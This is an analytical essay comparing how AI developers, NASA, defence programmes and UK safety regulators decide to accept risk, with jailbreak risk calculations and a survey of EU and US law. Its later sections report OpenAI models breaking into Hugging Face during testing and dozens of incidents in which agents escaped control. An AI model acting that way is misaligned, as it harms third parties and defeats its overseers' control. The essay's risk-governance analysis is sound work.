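NASA's original requirements for the shuttle did not allow foam from the external fuel tank to hit the spacecraft. Foam hit it on the first flight in 1981 and on many later ones. The shuttles kept returning, and managers came to treat the damage mainly as something to repair between flights.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a space shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. NASA launched the next shuttle before it had solved the problem. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

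Challenger's joint had at least remained under a formal constraint that someone had to keep waiving. Once managers saw foam as a maintenance problem, a new strike was much less likely to make anyone ask whether the shuttle was safe to fly. The requirement remained on paper, but in practice managers relied on the shuttle's past performance instead.

NASA made its technical authorities independent after the Columbia accident. This should make it easier for an engineer to stop a manager from accepting a known defect, though the technical authorities could also get used to a defect that never seems to cause an accident.

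### How do AI developers compare?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have some of the same features, but none has all of them.

| Question | Strongest formal rule | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Does a larger risk need a more senior decision-maker? | Defence: yes, at three levels | OpenAI: same leadership decision for High and Critical. Anthropic: board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role. Google DeepMind: not described |
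| Can independent experts withhold agreement? | NASA: yes, though senior officials can settle the dispute | OpenAI: advisers have no veto. Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve, but also accepts the risk. Google DeepMind: voting rules not public |
| Do the people at risk have a say? | NASA: the crew must consent | No |
| Does a particular person have to decide? | Federal computing: yes, with no delegation | OpenAI: chief executive or any designee. Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind: unnamed body |
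| Does the acceptance expire? | Federal computing: on a set date, or subject to regular review | Anthropic: Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind: reassessment after some changes or new evidence |

Under the defence table, most serious AI risks would need approval at the highest level. The model in section 1's invented example led to one attack every 38 years, so it would have about a 2.6% chance of causing one in a year of use. An attack that killed anyone would be catastrophic, which makes this a high risk. If every attacker gave up after one try, the chance would fall to 0.3%, but the risk would still be high. In either case, a defence programme would need its acquisition executive and a users' representative to agree to the risk.

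The table is also too coarse for AI because it puts an accident that kills one person in the same category as an attack that kills 5,000. A developer that borrowed it would need more categories at the top. But developers could easily copy the basic idea of requiring more senior approval for greater risks. An executive could accept the risk of a model below every threshold, while any model at the Critical level could need the board's approval. OpenAI's board committee can already halt a release, but it could decline to object without studying the evidence. Requiring its written agreement would make that less likely.

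Requiring independent concurrence, as NASA does, would probably change more. OpenAI would need the Safety Advisory Group's agreement, or a decision by someone above both the group and the managers who want the release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would no longer help decide whether to accept the risk. NASA separates checking the programme's judgement from making it, so that the same person isn't responsible for both.

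It is less clear who could consent for the public. Millions of people could be exposed to an attack that uses an AI model, and no developer can ask each of them for consent. A government health or security official could represent the public much as the users' representative represents users, but couldn't speak for people in other countries. Developers also can't copy NASA's limit on expected casualties without a reliable way to estimate those casualties.

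Military and NASA officials also act for a government that answers to voters, at least indirectly, while a developer's executives act for a company that profits from the release. Public officials aren't impartial either, because they have strong incentives to meet deadlines, as both shuttle accidents show. But the difference in whom they act for makes the lack of independent agreement more important at the companies.

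The rule against delegation would be easy for AI developers to adopt. A federal agency can choose an authorizing official well below its head, but that official can't delegate the decision. OpenAI could likewise name a designee in advance and bar that person from passing the decision on. Google DeepMind could say who makes the final decision in its Launch Review forum.

Some signs suggest that AI developers could drift as NASA did. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a known jailbreak still unpatched, and later relied on the GPT-5 system card to support a newer model's biology safeguards. Each decision may have been reasonable. But if nothing terrible happens, people can start to treat having accepted one risk as evidence that the next is acceptable. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether the yearly chance is 1% or one in a million.

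Developers have also reacted to warnings in ways that NASA did not. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk after incidents in which nobody died. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are the closest thing any of the three has to an authorisation that needs renewing, but if a report were late, Anthropic's models would stay on sale unless someone decided to withdraw them.

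## Could ALARP be applied to imperfect jailbreak resistance?

A developer could apply ALARP to its jailbreak safeguards with a short calculation. It would have to estimate how many people seriously try to misuse the model, how often they get past the safeguards, how much the model then helps them, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Nobody can estimate any of these well, and no developer appears to have published such a calculation for a model it has released.

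### A worked example

Every input in this table is invented.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts at a biological attack each year that seek the model's help | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 5% |
| Added chance of a successful attack if it does | 0.1% |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 10,000 |

With these inputs, one attacker a year gets past the safeguards. The model therefore adds 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one every 1,000 years, and 10 expected deaths a year.

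The frequency of attacks is five times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. If the limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, it is 1 in a million a year for an attack that kills 10,000, and the frequency of attacks is 1,000 times that limit.

| Change to the invented inputs | Frequency of attacks | Limit of 1 in 5,000 | Limit in proportion to deaths |
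|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 years | Fails | Fails |
| Attempts, bypass rate or added chance of success is ten times smaller | 1 in 10,000 years | Passes | Fails |
| All three are ten times smaller | 1 in a million years | Passes | Exactly at the limit |
| Only the death toll is ten times smaller | 1 in 1,000 years | Fails | Fails |

A safety team could pass the basic test by arguing that two people a year make a serious attempt rather than 20, and outsiders would struggle to disprove that. To pass the stricter test, the team would have to be ten times more optimistic about all three inputs that determine frequency.

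The result also depends on whose risk the developer measures. If all the deaths were in Britain, which has about 70 million people, each person's annual risk would average about 1 in 7 million. That is well inside the broadly acceptable region for individuals, though HSE says society's concerns often matter far more than individual risk in deciding whether a hazard is unacceptable.

### How much should a developer spend on a better safeguard?

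Suppose a stronger classifier would cut the bypass rate in the original case from 5% to 2.5%, preventing five deaths a year on average. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £10 million a year. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to install the classifier unless it cost more than £100 million a year.

The £2 million is close to an official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest covers financial costs such as lost production. Using the full £2,264,000 would raise the spending limit to about £113 million.

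In the original case, the risk is above HSE's limit, so £100 million isn't really a ceiling. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical plants said that an operator in this "intolerable" region must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, and that cost-benefit analysis and gross disproportion do not apply there. The calculation is more useful once the risk is below the limit. If only two people a year made a serious attempt, the same classifier would prevent half a death a year, and the developer could reject it if it cost more than £10 million.

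The proportional limit could require much more than the cost test. To get from one attack in 1,000 years to one in a million years by improving safeguards alone, the developer would have to cut the bypass rate from 5% to 0.005%, which takes about ten halvings. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 60,000 independent, realistic attempts without a success. But even a perfect safeguard would prevent only 10 deaths a year, which would justify spending up to £200 million. A developer that had spent that much could satisfy ALARP while remaining far above the limit.

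### Turning red-team results into an annual risk

The 5% is invented, and there is no published equivalent. OpenAI reports how often a model refuses individual prompts, but the calculation requires the probability that someone who keeps trying for weeks gets enough help to matter.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bypass rate with a measure of time. Its hypothetical developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests that represents an attacker's whole project, and records how long each tester takes to get useful answers to more and more of them. Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the result.

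The developer then estimates annual harm as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to persist, and *p(t)* is their chance of success after spending time *t*. The risk the model adds is R with the safeguarded model available minus R with no model.

Safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards, the attack takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds a day per answer, it takes 120 days. If 60% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 6% for 120, the safeguards cut the risk by a factor of ten, even though the model eventually gives every answer to anyone who persists.

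Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone publishes a universal jailbreak after release. With their example settings, the estimated risk takes three months to rise above the developer's threshold, because attackers still need time to complete their projects. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The simulation gives a reason for choosing a particular response time, while OpenAI's phrase "an acceptable time frame" gives none.

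The model rests on six simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them cautious. For instance, they assume that the number of attempts stays constant and that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards hinder them. They describe the result as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and give no estimate for any real product.

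Their attackers are also novices with less than $30,000 who must work for at least two weeks. The method is much less suitable for threats where an attacker needs only a few answers, because the developer may have no time to react. These threats include some cyberattacks, such as the kind that led to GPT-6 Astra being classed as a Critical model.

### What do estimates for real threats look like?

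The most detailed public estimate of biological risk comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. His model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would avoid being caught or stopped
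- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI passes two thresholds. The first is adding 10 percentage points, in a randomised trial, to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. The second is helping such people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates satisfactory. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

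| Estimate | Before AI passes the thresholds | After, with no further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic: Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic: reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year: Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year: reviewers' median | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

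The brackets show 90% ranges. Another study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

To turn these figures into the residual risk of a released model, a developer would have to estimate how much of the added risk its safeguards remove. In Righetti's central case, AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. Safeguards that removed 95% of this would leave about one extra epidemic every 2,350 years, which fails HSE's basic criterion. Safeguards that removed 99% would leave about one every 11,800 years, which passes. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if it kills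 more than 10,000 people, so both levels of risk would fail the limit that is scaled in proportion to deaths.

The risk without AI's help, about one epidemic every 670 years, is already above HSE's criterion. A developer would therefore have to compare the criterion with the risk its own model adds, which would bring back the problem of several developers each adding a little risk.

ALARP could also require very high spending. In Righetti's central case, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, so a safeguard that halved that increase would prevent 6,000. At £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of ten, developers would have to spend up to £120 billion a year on it, 1,200 times the figure in the invented example. This estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because the top of Righetti's range for deaths is about 250 times the bottom.

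Some of the disagreement is about facts that more work could settle. The reviewers split into two camps on whether anyone already has a virus design that could start an epidemic, and Righetti gave their answers on that question little weight. Averaging those answers would produce a view that few of the reviewers held. His thresholds are easier to check. In the laboratory trial described in section 5, novices with mid-2025 models did no better on the main tasks than those without, let alone 10 percentage points better. A similar trial of Astra would be much stronger evidence about its inherent risk than another written test.

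Researchers have used similar methods for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts estimated how success on hacking challenges would translate into success at developing and deploying malware. They thought the models of the time might raise a criminal group's chance of success by 5% to 10%. Those models included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind Astra, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

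*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that such work relies on experts because the links between a model's abilities and real harm are too complex to calculate directly. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, discusses them with the others and then estimates again. Repeating this for every new model would be slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries using language models to produce some of the estimates and compares these with human ones. This could keep the estimates up to date, but a developer would then be relying partly on AI to assess the risks of AI.

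### Should the limit apply to risk or to capability?

A developer with a numerical risk limit could estimate each model's risk and refuse to release any model whose risk exceeds the limit. Or it could work out in advance which capabilities would push the risk above the limit, and use those as its capability thresholds.

Working backwards in this way is the better use for now, because risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release by themselves, while developers can test capabilities fairly well. It would also explain why a threshold sits where it does, which most safety frameworks don't. For example, Righetti's calculation suggests that a 10-point rise in graduates' laboratory success, together with competent attack planning, would add about $100 billion a year in expected harm from deaths alone. He argues that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

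Developers still have no agreed numerical threshold to work backwards from. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found growing interest in thresholds among governments and standards bodies, but said it remained unclear which ones would be appropriate and how to set them.

### Who has applied ALARP to AI?

Proposals to apply ALARP to AI are older than the current safety frameworks. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) examined early AI systems that write software and recommended ALARP as a basis for choosing safeguards. It did not rank the safeguards, because their costs and benefits depend on the system. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) suggested ALARP as a "third way" between two drafts of the law, one requiring developers to reduce risk "as far as possible" and the other "as far as technically feasible". It argued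 that neither draft dealt properly with cost.

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) provide a full calculation in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, though for a much easier problem. Their team, which includes HSE staff, trained a model to find defects in X-ray images of welds. In 246 test images, it passed two of 64 cracked welds and seven of 45 porous ones as sound. They then compared the expected cost of inspecting every image by hand at £350 each, trusting the model completely, or sending an image to an inspector whenever the model flagged a possible serious defect.

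The best policy depends on how many welds are defective. If every defect were a crack, the mixed policy would be better than full manual inspection only when more than 87.2% of welds had no defect. Below that share, missed cracks would cost more than the model saved on inspections. Therefore, neither an error rate nor a jailbreak rate is enough on its own to show whether a model's risk is ALARP.

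They also allow for errors that testing didn't reveal. The model correctly identified all 60 test welds with a defect called lack of penetration, but under their statistical method, the estimated chance that it would pass such a weld as sound is still about 1.6%. A developer could likewise estimate the remaining chance of a jailbreak when a red-team exercise finds none.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies ALARP directly to frontier models. It argues that even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the severity in an ordinary risk assessment look infinite, and that ALARP eases this problem by letting the risk owner go ahead once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. It also recommends that developers try to remove a hazard before adding protections against it. For jailbreaks, developers would first ask whether they could keep dangerous biology out of the training data.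 Clymer and colleagues warn that such filtering may not work well, because much of the same knowledge has harmless uses.

### Five objections

Engineers can often estimate how quickly steel corrodes, but jailbreak resistance is harder to estimate because attackers change their methods. If a universal jailbreak in the worked example let every attempt through for one month of the year, the average bypass rate would rise from 5% to about 13%, and the expected frequency from one attack in 1,000 years to one in about 390. A public jailbreak might also encourage more people to try. Righetti allows for something similar by assuming that graduates become twice as likely to attempt an attack once AI makes success more plausible. These effects are hard to predict, but a developer can include them in the calculation and revise it as conditions change.

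The lack of an accident record is a bigger problem. Suppose each of the three inputs that determine frequency has a 90% range from ten times lower to ten times higher, and that the errors are independent. The combined 90% range then runs from roughly one attack in 54,000 years to one in 19 years. The average of all the possibilities is more than 15 times higher than the original estimate, because an input that turns out ten times too low adds far more attacks than one that is ten times too high removes. A developer that multiplied its best guesses would therefore understate the expected deaths and the amount it should spend to prevent them. MIRI makes a deeper objection that no adjustment to the inputs would fix. A list of threats drawn up in advance may leave out the one that matters, because a new kind of system can fail in ways that nobody can anticipate.

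For extreme losses, I don't think ALARP helps as much as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of reducing its probability, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate. ALARP would then require the developer to keep adding safeguards forever. To avoid this, someone has to give extinction a finite value or set a separate limit on its probability. If that limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it quickly becomes impossible to verify. For the 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's central case, it would be 1 in 250 million a year.

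Safeguards also burden people outside the company. The stricter classifier in section 1 blocked an extra 900,000 harmless questions a year. If it were the £100 million safeguard in the worked example and had no other costs, the developer would have to install it unless each of these refusals cost users more than about £111 on average. Most would cost far less, but a few could delay important medical research. Applying the factor of ten to lives lost this way gives absurd results, because it could require society to accept 50 deaths from delayed treatments to prevent five from attacks. The developer should first subtract lives lost from lives saved, then apply the factor only to money and inconvenience.

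Finally, the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. HSE describes its limits as the result of long deliberation and negotiation that reflects the values of those affected. A developer that adopted HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 would be using it without having gone through that process.

### Is a bad estimate better than a vague phrase?

Most of these objections apply just as much to a standard like "sufficiently minimized". An advisory group that uses that phrase must also estimate how many attackers there are, how they will adapt and how bad an attack would be. One member might think that two people a year make a serious attempt, while another thinks that 200 do, and both could vote for release without discovering that they disagree. If they had to write the numbers down, they would see where they disagree, and outsiders could check whether the company had quietly changed an input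 between models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that explicit safety cases are a useful way to stress-test a developer's reasoning.

People may trust the numbers too much. Di Francesco and colleagues quote a Bank of England review of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that banks' sophisticated mathematics had ended up "providing false assurance". A developer under pressure to release could create the same false assurance by adjusting the inputs until the result fell below the limit. This would be easier to catch if the developer published the ranges and showed which input would reverse the decision, and if people with no stake in the release chose the inputs.

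A developer could also use the part of ALARP that doesn't require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. HSE's withdrawn guidance reduced the duty to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Before a release, a developer could list the safeguards it had considered and rejected, such as stricter identity checks, a narrower launch or another month of outside testing, and state the expense or delay each would have involved. Under this approach, xAI would have had to explain why Grok 4.5 was so much cheaper to jailbreak than its competitors' best models, though it might have had a good answer.

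## What does the law require of a decision to accept risk?

Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as biological attacks or loss of human control. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026. Neither sets a maximum level of risk, so developers choose their own standard for accepting it, though the EU expects them to explain much more than California does about why they chose that standard and how each model meets it.

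### The EU Code of Practice

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the EU's AI Act "relatively vague" about how developers should decide whether to accept risk. The European Commission therefore published a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta said it would not sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

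Commitment 4, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the acceptance of risk. Under Measure 4.1, developers must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, they must define risk tiers that:

- are defined in terms of the model's capabilities, although they can also include its propensities or estimates of risk
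- are measurable
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached

The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that both are acceptable.

It must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. Suppose the developer in section 1's invented example had set a limit of one attack every 30 years. Its estimate of one every 38 years would narrowly pass, but a public universal jailbreak would raise the rate to one every ten years. A serious margin would have to allow for that. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

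Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which doesn't require the company to stop if a Risk Report finds that the risks outweigh the benefits.

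CSET considers it critical that developers set their criteria in advance, because they then can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. This protection is only partial, since a developer can finalise its framework as little as two weeks before a model goes on the market, and can revise it later if it records what changed and why. It must send the new version within five business days to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, so a developer couldn't loosen its standard without the regulator knowing.

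The developer also sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the developer made the decision. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit most of the supporting evidence up to 15 business days late, but not the justification. The public may see much less, because developers have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, according to CSET.

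AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomes the Code but argues that future rules should set explicit limits on risk, as aviation does. The US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, or about one every 114,000 years of continuous flight. The article accepts that regulators would struggle to set such limits for every AI risk now, for much the same reasons that developers give.

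### Does OpenAI's framework meet the Code?

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the Code. The published version is a summary, so the AI Office may have seen more detail.

| What the Code requires | What OpenAI published in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers for each of the four dangers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation |
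| At least one tier the model has not reached | No cyber tier above the level that GPT-6 Astra appears to have reached |
| A safety margin covering capabilities, tests and safeguards | "Appropriate" margins, with one example about capabilities |
| A decision on development, release and use | No deployment if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels; less detail on development and internal use |
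| A written justification and the conditions that would undermine it | Both |
| Oversight by a board committee or another suitable independent body | Oversight by the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited |

All the tiers OpenAI published describe capabilities, although it says its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates. For example, a model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In section 1's example, the model would be in the same tier whether its safeguards left one attack every 330 years or one every ten. The tiers therefore measure inherent risk at most. OpenAI judges the residual risk separately, considering "the scale and probability of harm", and gives no figure for what is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it must add measures that "sufficiently minimize" it, the same phrase it uses in its Preparedness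 Framework.

This is partly because the Code requires a developer to define its tiers by capability but lets it leave risk estimates out of them. The developer must still estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

OpenAI's third cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, which the company said Astra had met. The Code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, and OpenAI has no such cyber tier for Astra unless it has since added a fourth. This matters because a developer whose model is already in the top tier has no measurable point at which the next model would need stronger safeguards.

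OpenAI's lack of tiers for harmful manipulation also seems to conflict with the Code, which requires tiers based on capability for four dangers, including manipulation, and allows other criteria only for other dangers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand, since influence operations depend on how people use a model. That may be true, but OpenAI could still have set a measurable limit on what its monitoring finds. Even with such a limit, the Code would require tiers based on capability.

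OpenAI's example of a safety margin is its practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule this out. This accounts for uncertainty about what a model can do, but not for uncertainty about whether the safeguards will hold, which matters more once everybody agrees the model is dangerous.

The new framework is much stricter than the Preparedness Framework in one respect. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so an attack that killed 200 people would now count as severe harm.

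The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited have the oversight role because that company is legally the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. OpenAI shows them major changes to the framework, but doesn't say that they approve individual models or could stop a European release. The Code doesn't require them to have that power, but it does call for a company to assign responsibility for managing and monitoring risks and for checking the company's own work. The published framework doesn't specify who has these responsibilities.

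### What can the AI Office do if it disagrees?

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require stronger safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

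Developers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Office can overrule a developer's judgement after release, but by then people may have been using the model for months. It also prefers to start with discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice".

A fine may not change a developer's decision. In section 4's invented example, waiting two months for a better classifier would have cost the company $300 million. If its annual turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The company would then expect to save money by releasing early if it thought the chance of that fine was below one in two. An order to withdraw the model would probably cost it much more.

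The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a finding against either company.

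Any case would have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research. The Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. Signatories to the Code also promise to assess risks during development. If the exemption applies, that promise may be hardest to enforce during testing, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

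### Do the state laws set a limit?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require large developers to publish their own rules and follow them. The laws don't appear to set a level of acceptable risk.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

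New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a standard for acceptable risk. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but lawmakers dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor. "Unreasonable" is vague too, but a court could have decided what it meant without relying on the developer's own definition.

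The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028. Audits could catch failures that a company has missed, such as the eleven months in which Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic. But the law sets no limit on risk that an auditor could use to judge whether a company had accepted too much.

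Making companies follow their own rules gives their lawyers a reason to remove numbers from their frameworks and add phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable", which OpenAI uses about estimating risk. A prosecutor could prove a breach of a precise promise, such as xAI's limit on restricted queries, much more easily than a breach of a vague one. But publication makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly. OpenAI says it will publish major changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

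Two public accusations against OpenAI show how these laws might work in practice. Fortune reported in February 2026 that a watchdog had accused the company of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). The second accusation, described in section 4, concerned risk tiers missing from later system cards. OpenAI said both times that it was confident it had complied. Neither accusation appears to have led to an official finding, and only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53.

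### The US government's intervention in June

In June 2026 the federal government overrode a developer's decision to accept a risk, without using any of these laws. An executive order had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

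The government has some advantages over a developer in deciding whether to accept a risk. It doesn't profit from the release, and it may have intelligence about attackers that the developer lacks. It can also act quickly, as it did with Anthropic.

The government's acceptance standard is even less clear than the developers'. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without published criteria, a developer can't know in advance what evidence would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was too dangerous or for some other reason. The intervention shows that the government was willing to overrule Anthropic, but not that Anthropic had misjudged the risk.

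### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's wider safety practices. The case concerns risks that OpenAI accepted while developing and testing models, before any decision to release them.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face said the models had accessed five customer datasets.

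The remaining claims are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

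OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on comparing its promises with its conduct, much as a case under SB 53 would. The nuisance claim could go beyond that comparison, because a company can create a nuisance without breaking any promise. To decide it, a court might have to consider whether the risk OpenAI imposed on others was unreasonable, a judgment that none of the state AI laws directly requires.

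The fines could be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines, because a judge would then set conditions on risks that OpenAI had previously accepted on its own.
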